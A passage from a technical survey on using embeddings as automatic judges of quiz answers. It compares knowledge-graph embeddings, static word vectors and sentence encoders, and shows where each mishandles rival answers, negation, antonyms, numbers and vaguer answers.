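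RDF2vec has the lowest score in every row. Hubert and colleagues explain that it mixes similarity with relatedness and places the USA close to Washington, D.C. The Jaccard coefficient gives this pair no credit for being linked, because Washington's fact is that it is the capital of the USA and the USA's fact is that its capital is Washington, so the two don't match. The neighbours that this test penalises might still be useful in a search tool. The study also has no human ratings to check the Jaccard coefficient against, and Hubert and colleagues acknowledge that entity similarity has no accepted definition. The overlaps show how far two measures agree, and either measure could be the worse judge of a particular answer.

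Averages also hide large differences between classes of entity. On YAGO4-19K, TransE has an overlap of 0.636 for Spanish municipalities and 0.325 for music playlists, while TuckER has 0.551 and 0.627. On FB15K-237, the overlap for baseball players is 0.146 with TransE and 0.631 with TuckER. A builder who compared the two models only on Spanish municipalities would think TransE the better choice, even though TuckER has the higher overlap for playlists.

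Link-prediction scores are not a reliable way to choose the best model for similarity. The usual score is mean reciprocal rank, the average of 1 divided by the position of the right answer. On YAGO4-19K, BoxE scored 0.895, close to the best score of 0.905, but its one-hop overlap at ten neighbours was 0.146, lower than even RDF2vec's. TransE predicted links less well, at 0.762, but had about twice BoxE's overlap. Hubert and colleagues also correlated the two measures for each model and got mixed results, but each correlation uses only six graphs.

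### Distinctions within a type

A quiz grader often has to tell apart entities that belong to the same broad class. Jain, Kalo and colleagues, in *Do Embeddings Actually Capture Knowledge Graph Semantics?*, tested this by training classifiers to recover an entity's class from its vector. They used five link-prediction models and RDF2vec. The classifiers did very well at separating people, organisations, bodies of water and products. They did worse with types of person, such as artists and politicians, and worse again one level further down. For types of scientist, such as physicists and chemists, the F1 score fell below 20 out of 100. (F1 here is calculated from class labels instead of shared words.)

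Jain and colleagues compared these results with SDType, a method that uses no vectors. SDType takes the relations attached to an entity, works out which types usually have each relation, and averages the probabilities. It was competitive with the embeddings, especially on the finest classes. This suggests that training adds little for such distinctions, but the graph is also part of the problem. Nearly everyone has a birthplace and a citizenship, and few of the recorded relations belong only to chemists, so any method has little to distinguish them by.

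The relations that do appear in the graph also have very unequal influence. Hubert and colleagues counted the relations in the facts that bands in YAGO4-19K share with their ten nearest neighbours. Genre made up 90% of the total for TuckER. For RDF2vec, genre made up 60% and the place where the band was founded made up 32%. So if the reference answer is a punk band, the wrong answer most likely to score well is probably another punk band.

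In a later paper, *Towards Interpretable Embeddings*, Jain, Domingues and colleagues propose a way for the builder to choose which relations matter. Their method, InterpretE, trains a classifier for each chosen feature, such as being born in Europe, and uses the classifiers to turn the original vector into a short one with one dimension per feature. Entities with the same chosen features then lie close together. The training labels come from the graph, so when an entity's facts are complete, the grader could look the feature up instead. The method is more useful when facts are missing, provided the original vector still holds some information about them.

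### WordNet and broader terms

WordNet, a database of English word senses, seems a natural choice for a grader that must handle synonyms and broader terms, because it records those relations explicitly. In *Are Embedded Potatoes Still Vegetables?*, Cheng, Schlichtkrull and Emerson (2023) trained six link-prediction models on WN18RR, a subset of WordNet with 40,943 entries and 11 relations, and compared each model's cosines with the SimLex-999 ratings. Both columns in the table are multiplied by 100.

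| Model | Link prediction (mean reciprocal rank) | Correlation with SimLex-999 |
|---|---|---|
| rGAT | 49.98 | 28.92 |
| MuRP | 48.85 | 38.16 |
| KBGAT | 44.45 | 45.05 |
| DistMult | 42.47 | 28.76 |
| TransE | 34.49 | 48.60 |
| FuncE | 25.87 | 51.19 |

The best link predictor, rGAT, is almost the worst at word similarity, and the worst link predictor, FuncE, is the best at it. The correlation between the two scores is −0.749, but with only six models, unrelated scores would still produce a correlation at least this far from zero slightly less than 10% of the time. Without FuncE, which the study itself introduced, the correlation is −0.61. The results are good evidence that a high link-prediction score does not guarantee a good similarity measure, but much weaker evidence that better link prediction makes similarity worse.

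Two details of the method could affect the scores. WN18RR lacks some of the words, so Cheng and colleagues could compute a cosine for only 782 of the 999 pairs and gave the rest the median value. WordNet's entries are senses, so they averaged the vectors of all of a word's senses, including both the noun and verb senses of "dog". When they trained on a larger part of WordNet that covers every pair, FuncE scored 59.88, TransE 58.00 and DistMult 28.32, so missing words do not explain DistMult's poor result.

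TransE and DistMult also differ in how they score broader terms. In the TransE space, the cosine between "potato" and its immediate broader term, "solanaceous vegetable", is 0.775, and it falls to 0.547 for "vegetable", 0.168 for "food" and 0.024 for "physical entity". A grader could therefore set a threshold that accepts slightly vaguer answers and rejects much vaguer ones. DistMult gives −0.001, 0.639, 0.457 and −0.370 for the same four terms, so a grader using it would reject the closest broader term and might accept "vegetable".

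Scoring the fact instead of comparing vectors works only for the first step up the WordNet hierarchy. TransE correctly predicts the immediate broader term 84.41% of the time, but the term two steps up only 2.21% of the time. DistMult's accuracy falls from 83.96% to 10.08%. WordNet does not list the indirect links, because people can infer from the steps in between that a potato is a vegetable, so the training data never includes them as true facts.

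FuncE does better because its rule for broader terms allows for chains. It gives each entry a centre v and a size b, which can be pictured as a ball, and an entry f is broader than g when f's ball contains g's:

b_f − b_g ≥ ‖v_f − v_g‖

If vegetables contain solanaceous vegetables and those contain potatoes, then vegetables contain potatoes. FuncE is right 76.65% of the time on two-step chains like this and 47.5% on three-step chains. Containment also has a direction, while cosine similarity is the same both ways. A ball of size 5 at (0, 0) contains a ball of size 1 at (1, 2), but the smaller ball cannot contain the larger. A grader could use a rule like this to accept a more specific answer and reject a vaguer one.

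### Reading the graph directly

If the graph contains the fact needed to answer a question, the simplest way to grade the answer is to look up that fact. A lookup of (candidate, capital of, Australia) passes Canberra and fails Sydney without vectors or a threshold. An embedding helps only when the fact is missing or the builder wants to give partial credit.

The graph can also provide partial credit. Suppose Canberra and Sydney have four facts each and share two of them, being a city and being in Australia. They have six distinct facts between them, so their Jaccard coefficient is 2/6, or 0.33, and the grader can report exactly which facts matched. Common facts perhaps deserve less weight, since many entities are in Australia. *KG-Neighbor* (2026) includes a measure that gives rare facts more weight. It also uses the similarity between two items' facts to shorten the distance between their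 vectors, with a setting between 0 and 1 that controls the strength of the effect. Its measures require facts to match exactly, so living in Mannheim and living in Karlsruhe count as different even though the cities are in the same region.

Other direct measures use the position of two classes in a hierarchy. One version of Sem@K gives partial credit with the Wu–Palmer similarity:

σ = 2D / (a + b + 2D)

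D is the number of steps from the top of the hierarchy to the lowest class that contains both, and a and b are the numbers of steps from that class down to each of the two. Films and television shows are both one step below "work", which is one step below the top, so they score 2/(1 + 1 + 2) = 0.5. Films and parks share only the top and score 0. Two cities have the same class, so this measure would give Sydney the maximum score of 1.

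Ranking by path length between entities gives a different order. Canberra is one link from Australia and two from Sydney, so the containing region ranks ahead of the rival, whereas TransE ranks the rival first. But short paths are too common in a large graph to mean much. Portisch and Paulheim note that half of all entities in DBpedia, a graph extracted from Wikipedia, are within two steps of New York City.

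Some evidence suggests that simple methods can compete with learned vectors. Besides the SDType result, Hubert and colleagues cite work by Ilievski and colleagues showing that simpler heuristics consistently beat knowledge-graph embeddings on similarity tasks. The WordNet results are more mixed. Cheng and colleagues also tested Wnet2vec, which builds word vectors from the number and length of the paths between entries. It scored 41.56 on SimLex-999, ahead of three of the six link-prediction models but behind TransE. Since Wnet2vec compresses the paths into vectors, this result doesn't show how well reading the paths directly would work. A builder can test that easily by scoring the same labelled answers with both direct path measures and embeddings.

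### Answers with no place in the graph

A standard knowledge-graph embedding has vectors only for the entities it saw in training. *Automated Materials Data and Knowledge Extraction using Machine Learning* (2026), a review of methods for materials science, describes two ways to produce a vector for a new entity, either from its links to known entities or from its name and description. Alam and colleagues point out that methods that combine the vectors of neighbours fail on an entirely new graph, because the new entity has no known neighbours there. Methods that encode a description depend on a language model, so whether a near-miss counts as correct depends partly on how that model represents text.

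*INDIGENA* compares genes and diseases by their phenotypes, which are observable traits such as symptoms. A new disease therefore doesn't need its own vector, as long as its phenotypes already have vectors. For each phenotype of the disease, the method finds the most similar phenotype of the gene. It then does the same from gene to disease and averages the similarity scores from both directions. The same approach could work for an answer made up of several known entities, though it would still assume that the vectors of those entities measure similarity.

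The grader first has to link the answer's text to an entity, and similar names cause errors. *Knowledge Editing for Multi-Hop Question Answering Using Semantic Analysis* (2025) gives John Adams and John Hamm as an example. When it compared 500 text embeddings by dot product, the scores for identical entities overlapped heavily with those for similar ones. Cosine similarity separated them much more clearly. Words and entities can also be trained together. *Graph-Embedding Empowered Entity Retrieval* (2025) describes Wikipedia2Vec, which learns a shared space from Wikipedia's text and the links between its pages, so a grader can compare an answer's words directly with an entity.

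Linking determines several verdicts before the embedding is used. "Joe Biden" and "Joseph Biden" should link to the same entity and receive a perfect score, which makes aliases the easiest near-miss for this kind of judge. "Canbera" may not link to any entity unless the linker can handle misspellings. An explanation, such as why the sky is blue, usually has no entity to link to. And if the linker ignores the "not" in "not Canberra", the grader compares Canberra with itself and passes the answer with a cosine of 1.

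## Static word vectors as the judge

Static word vectors don't need a knowledge graph or an entity linker. Any word that appears often enough in a large collection of text gets a vector, so a grader can compare "hot" with "warm" as easily as Canberra with Sydney. But the vectors are learned only from which words appear near each other, and this causes most of their errors as a judge.

### How co-occurrence becomes a vector

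The best-known methods for learning static word vectors are word2vec, which includes the Skip-gram model, and GloVe. Skip-gram gives each word two vectors: a word vector, which users keep, and a context vector, which represents the word when it appears near another. Training pairs each word with its neighbours inside a window. For every real pair, it makes k fake pairs by drawing words at random, a technique that Mikolov and colleagues call negative sampling. They found a k of 5 to 20 useful for small training sets, while 2 to 5 can be enough for large ones. Training raises the dot product of the word and context vectors for real pairs and lowers it for fake ones.

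The target of this procedure can be calculated. Training treats a dot product x as a probability, 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), that a pair is real. If a pair turns up N times in the text and F times among the fakes, the best probability is N/(N + F), which makes x equal to log(N/F). When training draws the fakes in proportion to word frequency, F is k times the number of meetings that chance alone would produce. So

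w·c ≈ log( P(w, c) / (P(w) P(c)) ) − log k

where P(w, c) is the pair's share of all pairs, and P(w) and P(c) are the shares of the two words. The first term is the pointwise mutual information (PMI). If chance predicts one meeting per million pairs and the text contains eight, the PMI is log 8, or 2.08. With k = 5, the target is 2.08 − 1.61 = 0.47. Vectors with a few hundred entries can only approximate these targets for a whole vocabulary.

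GloVe first counts all the word pairs, then fits each pair's dot product, plus a correction for each word, to the logarithm of the pair's count. *Why So Down?* (2019) reports that the corrections closely track word frequency, which leaves the dot products close to PMI. The two methods should therefore give similar results, and *Swivel* (2016) cites a controlled comparison in which they differed only modestly.

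Suppose "hot" and "cold" have the same PMI with every context word. Then hot·c = cold·c for every context vector c, so the difference between the two word vectors is at right angles to every context vector. If the context vectors span the space, that difference must be zero, so the two words have the same vector. This can happen even if the words never appear together.

Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, tested a similar effect with the names of months in Wikipedia. They replaced the counts of months appearing near each other with the counts expected by chance. The resulting vectors still formed a circle in calendar order because many other words are seasonal. For example, "ski" appears near "December" more often than near "August".

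Karkada and colleagues also found that two years appear together less often the further apart they are, and that vectors for US states partly reproduce the map. A grader built on such vectors will probably give high scores to a date one year out or to a neighbouring state, although the quiz rules described earlier reject both.

### The errors that follow

Antonyms fit into the same sentences, since water, weather and drinks can all be hot or cold. So do competing answers of the same type, such as two cities in one country. When Mikolov and colleagues added the vectors for "Vietnam" and "capital", the closest entry was Hanoi and the next was Ho Chi Minh City, the country's largest city but not its capital. Similarly, Sydney is Australia's largest city, but Canberra is the capital.

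How close associates are to each other depends on the size of the context window. With a narrow window, most context words are immediate neighbours that any city name might have, such as "in" or "downtown". A wide window adds words about the topic, such as "senator" and "minister", which appear around both Canberra and Parliament House. Widening the window should therefore raise the scores of associates. Mikolov and colleagues used a window of five words in some experiments and the entire sentence in their largest one, so the scores of associates can differ a good deal between two sets of word2vec vectors.

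A word with several senses has only one vector, which has to fit all its contexts. In the Wikipedia vectors, "May" was out of place among the months because it shared a vector with the verb "may". Karkada and colleagues had converted the text to lower case, which made the two words identical, and they left "May" out when they calculated the axes of the circle. A language model that read the word in a sentence about months did not have this problem.

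Phrases cause more trouble because most of them have no vector of their own. Mikolov and colleagues trained vectors for common phrases such as "New York Times", but a grader has to build a vector for any other phrase, usually by averaging the vectors of its words. Averaging ignores word order, so "Sydney, not Canberra" and "Canberra, not Sydney" get the same vector. It also removes most of the effect of "not". If two vectors of length one have cosine s, each has cosine √((1 + s)/2) with their average. The cosine between "not Canberra" and "Canberra" is therefore at least 0.707 unless the cosine between "not" and "Canberra" is negative. In a longer answer, "not" is a smaller part of the average and has even less effect.

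The table applies this reasoning to the Canberra candidates. These are expectations from the way the vectors are trained, not measurements.

| Candidate | Expected result against "Canberra" | Right verdict in a quiz |
|---|---|---|
| Canberra, ACT | loses similarity, because "act" in lower-case text is also a common verb | pass |
| Australian Capital Territory | close if the phrase has its own vector; otherwise blurred by other uses of "capital" | fail |
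| Sydney | close, because it shares many contexts | fail |
| Parliament House | closer with a wide window than with a narrow one | fail |
| not Canberra | close, because half of the average is "Canberra" | fail |
| Canbera | no vector if the misspelling is rare; close if it is common | pass |

The vector for "Canberra, ACT" and the vector for "not Canberra" are each the average of the vector for "Canberra" and that of one common word, so a threshold could accept the first and reject the second only by luck. Whether "Canbera" has a vector depends on the vocabulary. Mikolov and colleagues dropped words that occurred fewer than five times, and Karkada and colleagues kept only the 25,000 most frequent. FastText, a later method, also learns vectors for fragments of words, so it can build one for the misspelling.

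### Performance against human ratings

Static vectors match human ratings of relatedness much better than ratings of similarity. In *Invariance and identifiability issues for word embeddings*, Carrington, Bharath and Preston (2019) tested published word2vec and GloVe vectors on WordSim-353 for relatedness and SimLex-999 for similarity. In *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) compared FastText with vectors from the language model LLaMA3-70B, using the rated word pairs in MTurk-771 for relatedness. The figures are rank correlations with the human ratings.

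| Vectors | Relatedness | Similarity (SimLex-999) |
|---|---|---|
| GloVe | 0.601 (WordSim-353) | 0.371 |
| word2vec | 0.700 (WordSim-353) | 0.441 |
| FastText | 0.753 (MTurk-771) | 0.464 |
| LLaMA3-70B, compared by cosine | 0.668 (MTurk-771) | 0.705 |
| LLaMA3-70B, compared by rank correlation | 0.755 (MTurk-771) | 0.771 |

The language model does far better on similarity. On relatedness, it at best matches FastText, and only when the vectors are compared by the rank order of their entries. FastText does better with cosine. For each set of vectors, Xu and colleagues chose the measure that best fitted the human data. This choice made a large difference for the language model and little for the others.

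The two kinds of vector also came from different inputs. FastText used only the word, while LLaMA3-70B was given a series of dictionary-style descriptions, each followed by an arrow and the word it described, and then a new description ending in an arrow. Xu and colleagues used the model's internal state at that last arrow as the concept's vector. Because the description specified which sense was meant, part of LLaMA3-70B's advantage may come from the definitions. A grader using this method would need a description of every candidate answer.

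Xu and colleagues also used the vectors to assign 962 everyday concepts to 23 categories, such as animals and food. LLaMA3-70B was right 90.6% of the time and FastText 77.9%. Static vectors could therefore be somewhat useful for checking only that an answer is the right type of thing, though FastText put about one in five concepts in the wrong category.

### Adding knowledge from dictionaries and graphs

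Dieudonat, Han and colleagues (2020) point out in *Exploring the Combination of Contextual Word Embeddings and Knowledge Graph Embeddings* that static vectors do not explicitly record relations such as synonymy. Retrofitting adds this information after training. It uses a list of linked words, for example from WordNet or a paraphrase database, and repeatedly moves the vectors of linked words closer together while keeping each one near its original position.

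In a common version of retrofitting, a word's new vector is halfway between its original vector and the average of its linked words' new vectors. Suppose two synonyms start at (1, 0) and (0, 1), with a cosine of 0, and are linked only to each other. They end up at (2/3, 1/3) and (1/3, 2/3), with a cosine of 0.8. Retrofitting can therefore raise the similarity score of a synonym that rarely shares contexts with the reference, but it does not push antonyms such as "hot" and "cold" apart.

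Counter-fitting moves synonyms closer together and listed antonyms apart until they reach a set distance, while trying to preserve the rest of each word's neighbourhood. This addresses the antonym problem, but only for pairs on the list. Sydney and Canberra wouldn't be on it because they aren't antonyms. Someone could add the pair, but they would have to do the same for every wrong answer, and a grader with such a list could look answers up without using the vectors.

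ConceptNet Numberbatch uses an extended form of retrofitting to combine word2vec and GloVe vectors with ConceptNet, a graph of everyday knowledge. It also has vectors for terms found only in the graph, which helps with rare words and phrases. But ConceptNet's links include "used for" and "at location" as well as synonyms, so they can bring related words closer together even when their meanings differ. Two cities linked to the same country should also move closer, much as they do in TransE.

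Xu and colleagues tested DeConf, which adds dictionary knowledge to word2vec by using WordNet to split each word's single vector into separate vectors for its senses. It scored 0.513 on SimLex-999, compared with 0.441 for the plain word2vec vectors that Carrington and colleagues tested. The gain is useful, but most of the gap to the language model remains, and the two studies may have handled the word pairs differently.

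### When training does not determine the cosine

Word2vec and GloVe fit the dot products between word vectors and context vectors, but a grader compares word vectors with each other. Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024) show in *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?* that this mismatch makes cosine similarity arbitrary in some models.

The word vectors (1, 1) and (1, 0) have a cosine of 1/√2, or 0.707. Stretching the second axis threefold for all word vectors changes these two to (1, 3) and (1, 0), and their cosine falls to 1/√10, or 0.316. Dividing the second entry of every context vector by three compensates for the stretch. The context vector (2, 3), for example, becomes (2, 1). Its dot product with the first word was 1 × 2 + 1 × 3 = 5 and is now 1 × 2 + 3 × 1 = 5, and its dot product with the second word stays at 2. The model makes exactly the same predictions, so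 both versions fit its training data equally well.

Stretching one axis of the vector space can change a grader's verdicts. Suppose the reference word is at (1, 1) and two candidates are at (1, 0) and (0, 1). Both have a cosine of 0.707 with the reference and pass a threshold of 0.7. Stretching the second axis by a factor of 3 raises the second candidate's score to 0.949 and lowers the first's to 0.316, so the first now fails. Stretching the first axis instead would reverse the two verdicts.

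The proof by Steck and colleagues covers linear matrix factorisation, which approximates a table of data (in their case, which users chose which items) by multiplying two smaller tables of vectors. Training usually includes a penalty that keeps the numbers small. If the penalty applies only to the product of the two tables, the dimensions of one table can be stretched by any amount as long as those of the other shrink to match. In an extreme case, one such stretch gives every pair of different items a cosine of 0. If the penalty applies to each table separately, stretching one and shrinking the other changes the penalty, and the solution is unique except for rotations, which do not affect cosines. Steck and colleagues leave open whether those unique cosines are the best measure of meaning.

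Carrington and colleagues had already extended the point to word2vec and GloVe, whose training objectives also depend only on the product of word and context vectors. In their tests on published vectors, an adjustment that evens out the axes without using human ratings lowered word2vec's score on WordSim-353 from 0.700 to 0.645 and raised its score on SimLex-999 from 0.441 to 0.475. Stretching each axis to fit the ratings raised the SimLex-999 score to 0.583, but that figure overstates the benefit because they chose the 300 stretches and scored the result on the same word pairs.

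In practice, the starting values and the training procedure determine which of the possible solutions training reaches. Karkada and colleagues show that if the word and context vectors start suitably matched, idealised training keeps them balanced and removes the freedom to stretch the axes. When Carrington and colleagues stretched the axes of published GloVe vectors at random, the original vectors scored better than most of the altered ones. So the cosines of published vectors carry information about meaning, even though the objective does not guarantee it.

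The argument is only suggestive for deep networks. Steck and colleagues expect similar problems there but do not prove that they occur. Cain (2026), in *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces*, altered the internal vectors of two small image classifiers and adjusted the next layer to compensate. Predictions stayed the same, but each item's ten nearest neighbours before and after the change had an average Jaccard coefficient of 0.72, equivalent to sharing about eight of the ten. This shows that nearest neighbours in those networks can change without affecting predictions, but Cain introduced the distortion deliberately, so the result does not show that ordinary training produces one.

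Bouhsine (2026), in *In Defense of Cosine Similarity*, replies by blaming the training rather than the cosine. If training forces every word vector to have length one, stretching an axis breaks that rule for all but specially arranged sets of vectors. Rescaling the vectors to length one after training does not help, because it leaves their cosines unchanged. For example, the cosine of (1, 3) and (1, 0) is 0.316 before and after rescaling. A builder should therefore check whether training used cosine or unit-length vectors, since standard word2vec and GloVe used neither.

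### Where a static space is still a sensible choice

Static vectors suit tasks where relatedness is the right criterion, such as finding passages on a topic or grouping answers by subject before a person reads them. The best evidence is FastText's result on MTurk-771, which a far larger model did not beat. Static vectors work best when candidates are single words or fixed names, because no vectors need to be averaged.

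Static word vectors are also easy to inspect, and they are fast because the grader looks each word up in a table instead of running a neural network. Karkada, Simon and colleagues (2025), in *Closed-Form Training Dynamics Reveal Learned Features and Linear Structure in Word2Vec-like Models*, calculated the final vectors of a close approximation to word2vec from the statistics of the text and the training settings alone. A builder who wonders why two words are close can therefore look for the cause in the co-occurrence counts.

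Static word vectors are a poor choice for marking a quiz unless something else handles rival answers, antonyms and negation. They could still sort answers for a stronger judge, as long as low scores don't lead to automatic rejection, because a correct answer in unusual words may score lower than the name of a wrong city.

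## Sentence encoders as the judge

A sentence encoder can preserve word order and the effect of "not", unlike an average of static word vectors. How well it does so depends largely on the pairs of texts it was trained on.

### From tokens to one vector

Most current sentence encoders are transformers, the type of neural network behind modern language models. A transformer splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each token a starting vector. It then updates these vectors in a series of layers through a process called attention. In each layer, the network computes three vectors for every token: a query q, a key k and a value v. To update token i, it compares that token's query with the keys of the tokens it can read and converts the results into weights:

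wᵢⱼ = exp(qᵢ·kⱼ / √d) / Σₘ exp(qᵢ·kₘ / √d)

Here d is the number of entries in a key, and the weights for each token i add up to 1. The layer uses these weights to average the value vectors and adds the result to token i's vector. In "April and May", a large weight on "April" can move the vector for "May" towards its meaning as a month and away from its meaning as a verb. In the same way, "Sydney, not Canberra" and "Canberra, not Sydney" can end up with different vectors.

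The encoder still has to turn the token vectors into one vector for the text, a step called pooling. Rizwan, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models*, give formulas for the two standard choices. For a text of T tokens with final vectors h₁ to h_T:

- Mean pooling takes the average, (h₁ + … + h_T) / T.
- Last-token pooling takes h_T alone. This suits models that read from left to right, because only the last token comes after all the others.

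A third option is to use the vector of a special token that stands for the whole text. *A Comparative Study on Structural and Semantic Properties of Sentence Embeddings* (Kalinowski and An, 2020) describes this option for BERT, an early transformer.

Mean pooling could in principle dilute a small change such as one wrong name. Adeola (2026) chose a last-token encoder in *Focus On Facts* for that reason. But Rizwan and colleagues found that, with ordinary language models, mean pooling usually separated paraphrases from wrong statements better than the last token did.

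### The contrastive loss

In contrastive training, the usual way to bring paired texts together, each example has an anchor A and a positive P, a text that should be close to the anchor. It may also have a hard negative N, a text that looks similar but should be further away. The loss in Adeola's version is

L = −log [ exp(s(A, P)/τ) / Σ_D exp(s(A, D)/τ) ]

- s is the cosine similarity of two texts.
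- The numerator grows as the positive moves closer to the anchor.
- The sum in the denominator covers every text D that competes for the anchor: the positive itself, the hard negative, and the positives and negatives of the other examples in the same batch.
- τ is the temperature, which Adeola set at 0.05. A lower temperature makes small differences in cosine matter more.

Suppose the positive has a cosine of 0.9 with the anchor and there is one negative. If the negative's cosine is 0.95, the loss is 1.31. The loss falls to 0.13 if the negative's cosine is 0.8, and to about 0.000006 if it is 0.3. Random texts are usually easy to separate, so they soon stop affecting training. Unless some examples include hard negatives such as "not Canberra", the loss does little to move such texts away from "Canberra".

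Sentence-BERT, an influential encoder from 2019, learned from labelled pairs of sentences by predicting either a three-way label or a similarity score. SimCSE, from 2021, used a contrastive loss. One version needed no labelled pairs. It encoded each sentence twice, with different parts of the network randomly switched off, and treated the two results as a positive pair. Another version used entailed sentences (sentences that must be true if the anchor is) as positives and contradictions as hard negatives. Current embedding models usually start from larger networks and train on many kinds of pairs.

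### What different pairs teach

Training on entailment pairs teaches an encoder to place a text near the statements it entails. "A person in an orange shirt reaching up" entails "A person is reaching up", so this training can bring a less detailed answer close to the reference. The contradictions used as hard negatives help a grader more. *When Claims Evolve* (2025) tested how well encoders find a fact-check after someone has edited the claim. Sentence-T5, which was trained mainly on entailment data, was much more sensitive to negation than encoders with more varied training data. That sensitivity is a weakness when searching for fact-checks, but a grader needs it to distinguish a correct answer from its negation.

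Question-answer pairs train an encoder on a different relation, since a question and its answer do not mean the same thing. The relation between searches and clicked pages is looser still, because someone who searches for Australia's capital might click on a page about Parliament House. An encoder trained on either kind of pair should be good at judging whether a text is relevant, and may well give high scores to answers that are only associated with the correct one.

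Developers can also choose training pairs for a narrower purpose. *Domain-Specific Text Embedding Models for Entity Resolution* (2026) describes training data for matching business and personal records. The positives include abbreviations, initials and transliterations, and the negatives are different entities that share a name or part of an address. *Embeddings for Preferences, Not Semantics* (2026) reports that retraining Sentence-T5 to follow people's preferences raised its accuracy on difficult examples from 48.3% to 80.0%.

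### BERTScore and word-by-word matching

BERTScore, the metric that did poorly in the answer-grading studies by Bulian and by Yotkova and their colleagues, skips pooling and compares token vectors directly:

1. Run the candidate and the reference separately through a transformer to get a vector for each token in context.
2. Compute the cosine of every candidate token with every reference token.
3. For each candidate token, take its highest cosine with any reference token. The average of these is the precision P.
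4. For each reference token, take its highest cosine with any candidate token. The average of these is the recall R.
5. Combine them as F1 = 2PR / (P + R).

Suppose the reference is "infrequent rain", the candidate is "rain", and each word is one token. If the candidate's "rain" has a cosine of 0.95 with the reference's "rain" and 0.50 with "infrequent", then precision is 0.95, recall is (0.95 + 0.50)/2 = 0.725 and F1 is 0.82. Swapping the candidate and the reference swaps precision and recall but leaves F1 unchanged. A grader that uses both precision and recall can therefore detect that something is missing or added, which a single cosine cannot show. It still can't easily tell whether an addition is harmless, because "Canberra, ACT" and "not Canberra" both add something to the reference "Canberra".

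Word-by-word matching is at best slightly better at recognising equivalent sentences than comparing one vector per text. In *Computation Over Geometry*, Deng (2026) tested sentence pairs that share most of their words. Only some of the pairs were paraphrases, and Deng selected them so that counting shared words would not help. The measure was AUC, the chance that a random paraphrase pair scores higher than a random non-paraphrase pair, where 0.5 is guessing. Dedicated sentence encoders mostly scored between 0.55 and 0.65, and the best scored 0.70. A token-matching score similar to BERTScore's recall, computed with general language models, scored 0.62 to 0.71.

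### Negation and shared wording

People usually negate a sentence by changing a word or two, but they replace most of the words when they rephrase it. Frias measured the word overlap with the Jaccard coefficient, which was about 0.72 between an instruction and its natural reversal and about 0.06 between an instruction and a complete rewrite. An encoder that responds to wording will therefore score the reversal higher than the rewrite. For example, two otherwise matching instructions that began "Withhold the study drug" and "Administer the study drug" had a cosine similarity of 0.9608.

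To separate wording from meaning, Frias wrote four variants of each of 20 sentences. Two kept the meaning and two changed it, and within each pair one stayed close to the original wording while the other did not. When reversals with similar wording were compared with paraphrases in different wording, the AUC was exactly 0 in 13 of 18 tests, meaning that every reversal scored as closer to the original than every paraphrase. With wording balanced, the AUC ranged from 0.440 to 0.815. The two strongest encoders reached 0.79 to 0.90 when reversals and paraphrases were equally close in wording. So some encoders are sensitive to negation, but differences in wording can outweigh it. Real answers are not balanced in this way, and a standard answer grader accepted 42.5% to 85% of wrong answers, depending on the encoder. Each combination had only ten pairs, so the exact figures are uncertain.

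A larger test reports error rates separately for each relation. In *Sentence Smith*, Li, Michail and colleagues (2025) converted sentences into graphs of their meaning, made one change to each graph and turned the changed graph back into text. They compared the original sentence with a paraphrase and with the altered version. The table gives the share of cases, across 29 encoders, in which the altered version scored at least as high as the paraphrase.

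| Change | Encoder fooled |
|---|---|
| Antonym | 30.96% |
| Negation | 29.17% |
| Swapped roles | 20.84% |
| Omitted detail | 10.33% |
| Broader term | 8.69% |

The last two figures are weak evidence about vague answers, because the study kept only changes that a separate model classified as contradictions, such as turning "Penguins can't fly" into "Birds can't fly". Many vaguer answers don't contradict the reference.

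In the same study, an encoder that averages static vectors scored lowest on the harder set of paraphrases, at 0.34, and Sentence-T5 scored highest, at 0.80. GTR, which also starts from the T5 language model but was trained on search questions and passages, scored 0.58. Other details of their training differ, but the gap fits the idea that entailment pairs teach an encoder more about contradiction than search data does. General benchmarks are only a rough guide to performance on this test, since the correlation between their rankings and its ranking was 0.54.

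A follow-up suggests that encoders now detect negation more easily than some other changes. Michail, Psychias and colleagues (2026), in *ALEE*, gave 14 encoders an English sentence, an altered version and a translation of the original, and checked which English sentence was closer to the translation. Negation was the easiest of the four changes to detect, while antonyms, swapped roles and broader terms were harder and roughly equal. The difference from the earlier result probably comes partly from the design. A translation shares few words with either English sentence, so the altered version gains less from copying the original's wording. The earlier result may be more relevant to most graders, because they compare answers in one language.

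Longer texts make small changes harder to detect. In Michail and colleagues' tests, accuracy fell by about 15% from single sentences to paragraphs, although only one sentence had changed. In an example from *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026), changing "may be available" to "may very well be available" in a long sentence about grants gave a cosine of 0.96 with the original, while negating the sentence gave 0.98.

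### Names, numbers and roles

Studies of changed names seem to conflict. Rizwan and colleagues tested two large encoders on short statements such as "Justin Fleming was originally from". Both encoders almost always placed a paraphrase closer to the original than a similar statement about another person. Adeola used a much smaller encoder to compare passages with rewrites and with near-copies containing one false fact, such as "beryllium" instead of "magnesium". The false copy scored higher than the rewrite 99.58% of the time, with an average cosine of 0.992 against 0.827.

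Length probably explains much of this gap. Adeola's passages averaged 116 words, so one name was a tiny part of the text, and the rewrites were about five times as long. The extra length lowered the rewrites' scores, as those that had expanded most scored furthest below the false copies. The 99.58% figure is therefore a poor estimate for one-word answers, but it clearly shows the risk of comparing a concise reference with a wordy answer.

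Sentence encoders can confuse even short names when they look alike. *Corporate-Family Resolution Is Not a String-Matching Problem* (2026) used a small encoder, MiniLM, to match company names. MiniLM falsely matched none of the random pairs but 6.5% of the pairs chosen to look alike.

Numbers are a more persistent problem. *Revealing the Numeracy Gap* (Deng, Duan et al., 2025) tested 13 encoders on 1,000 financial questions, such as "Who owns over 15% of the company?", each with two answers that differed only in the number. On average, the correct answer was closer to the question 54% of the time. Encoders built from language models averaged 56% and older types 51%. The best single result was 74.2%, for values such as 0.8, but average accuracy on four-digit integers was 50.0%, no better than guessing. This task is harder than noticing that two numbers differ, because the vectors must reflect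 that 20% is over 15%.

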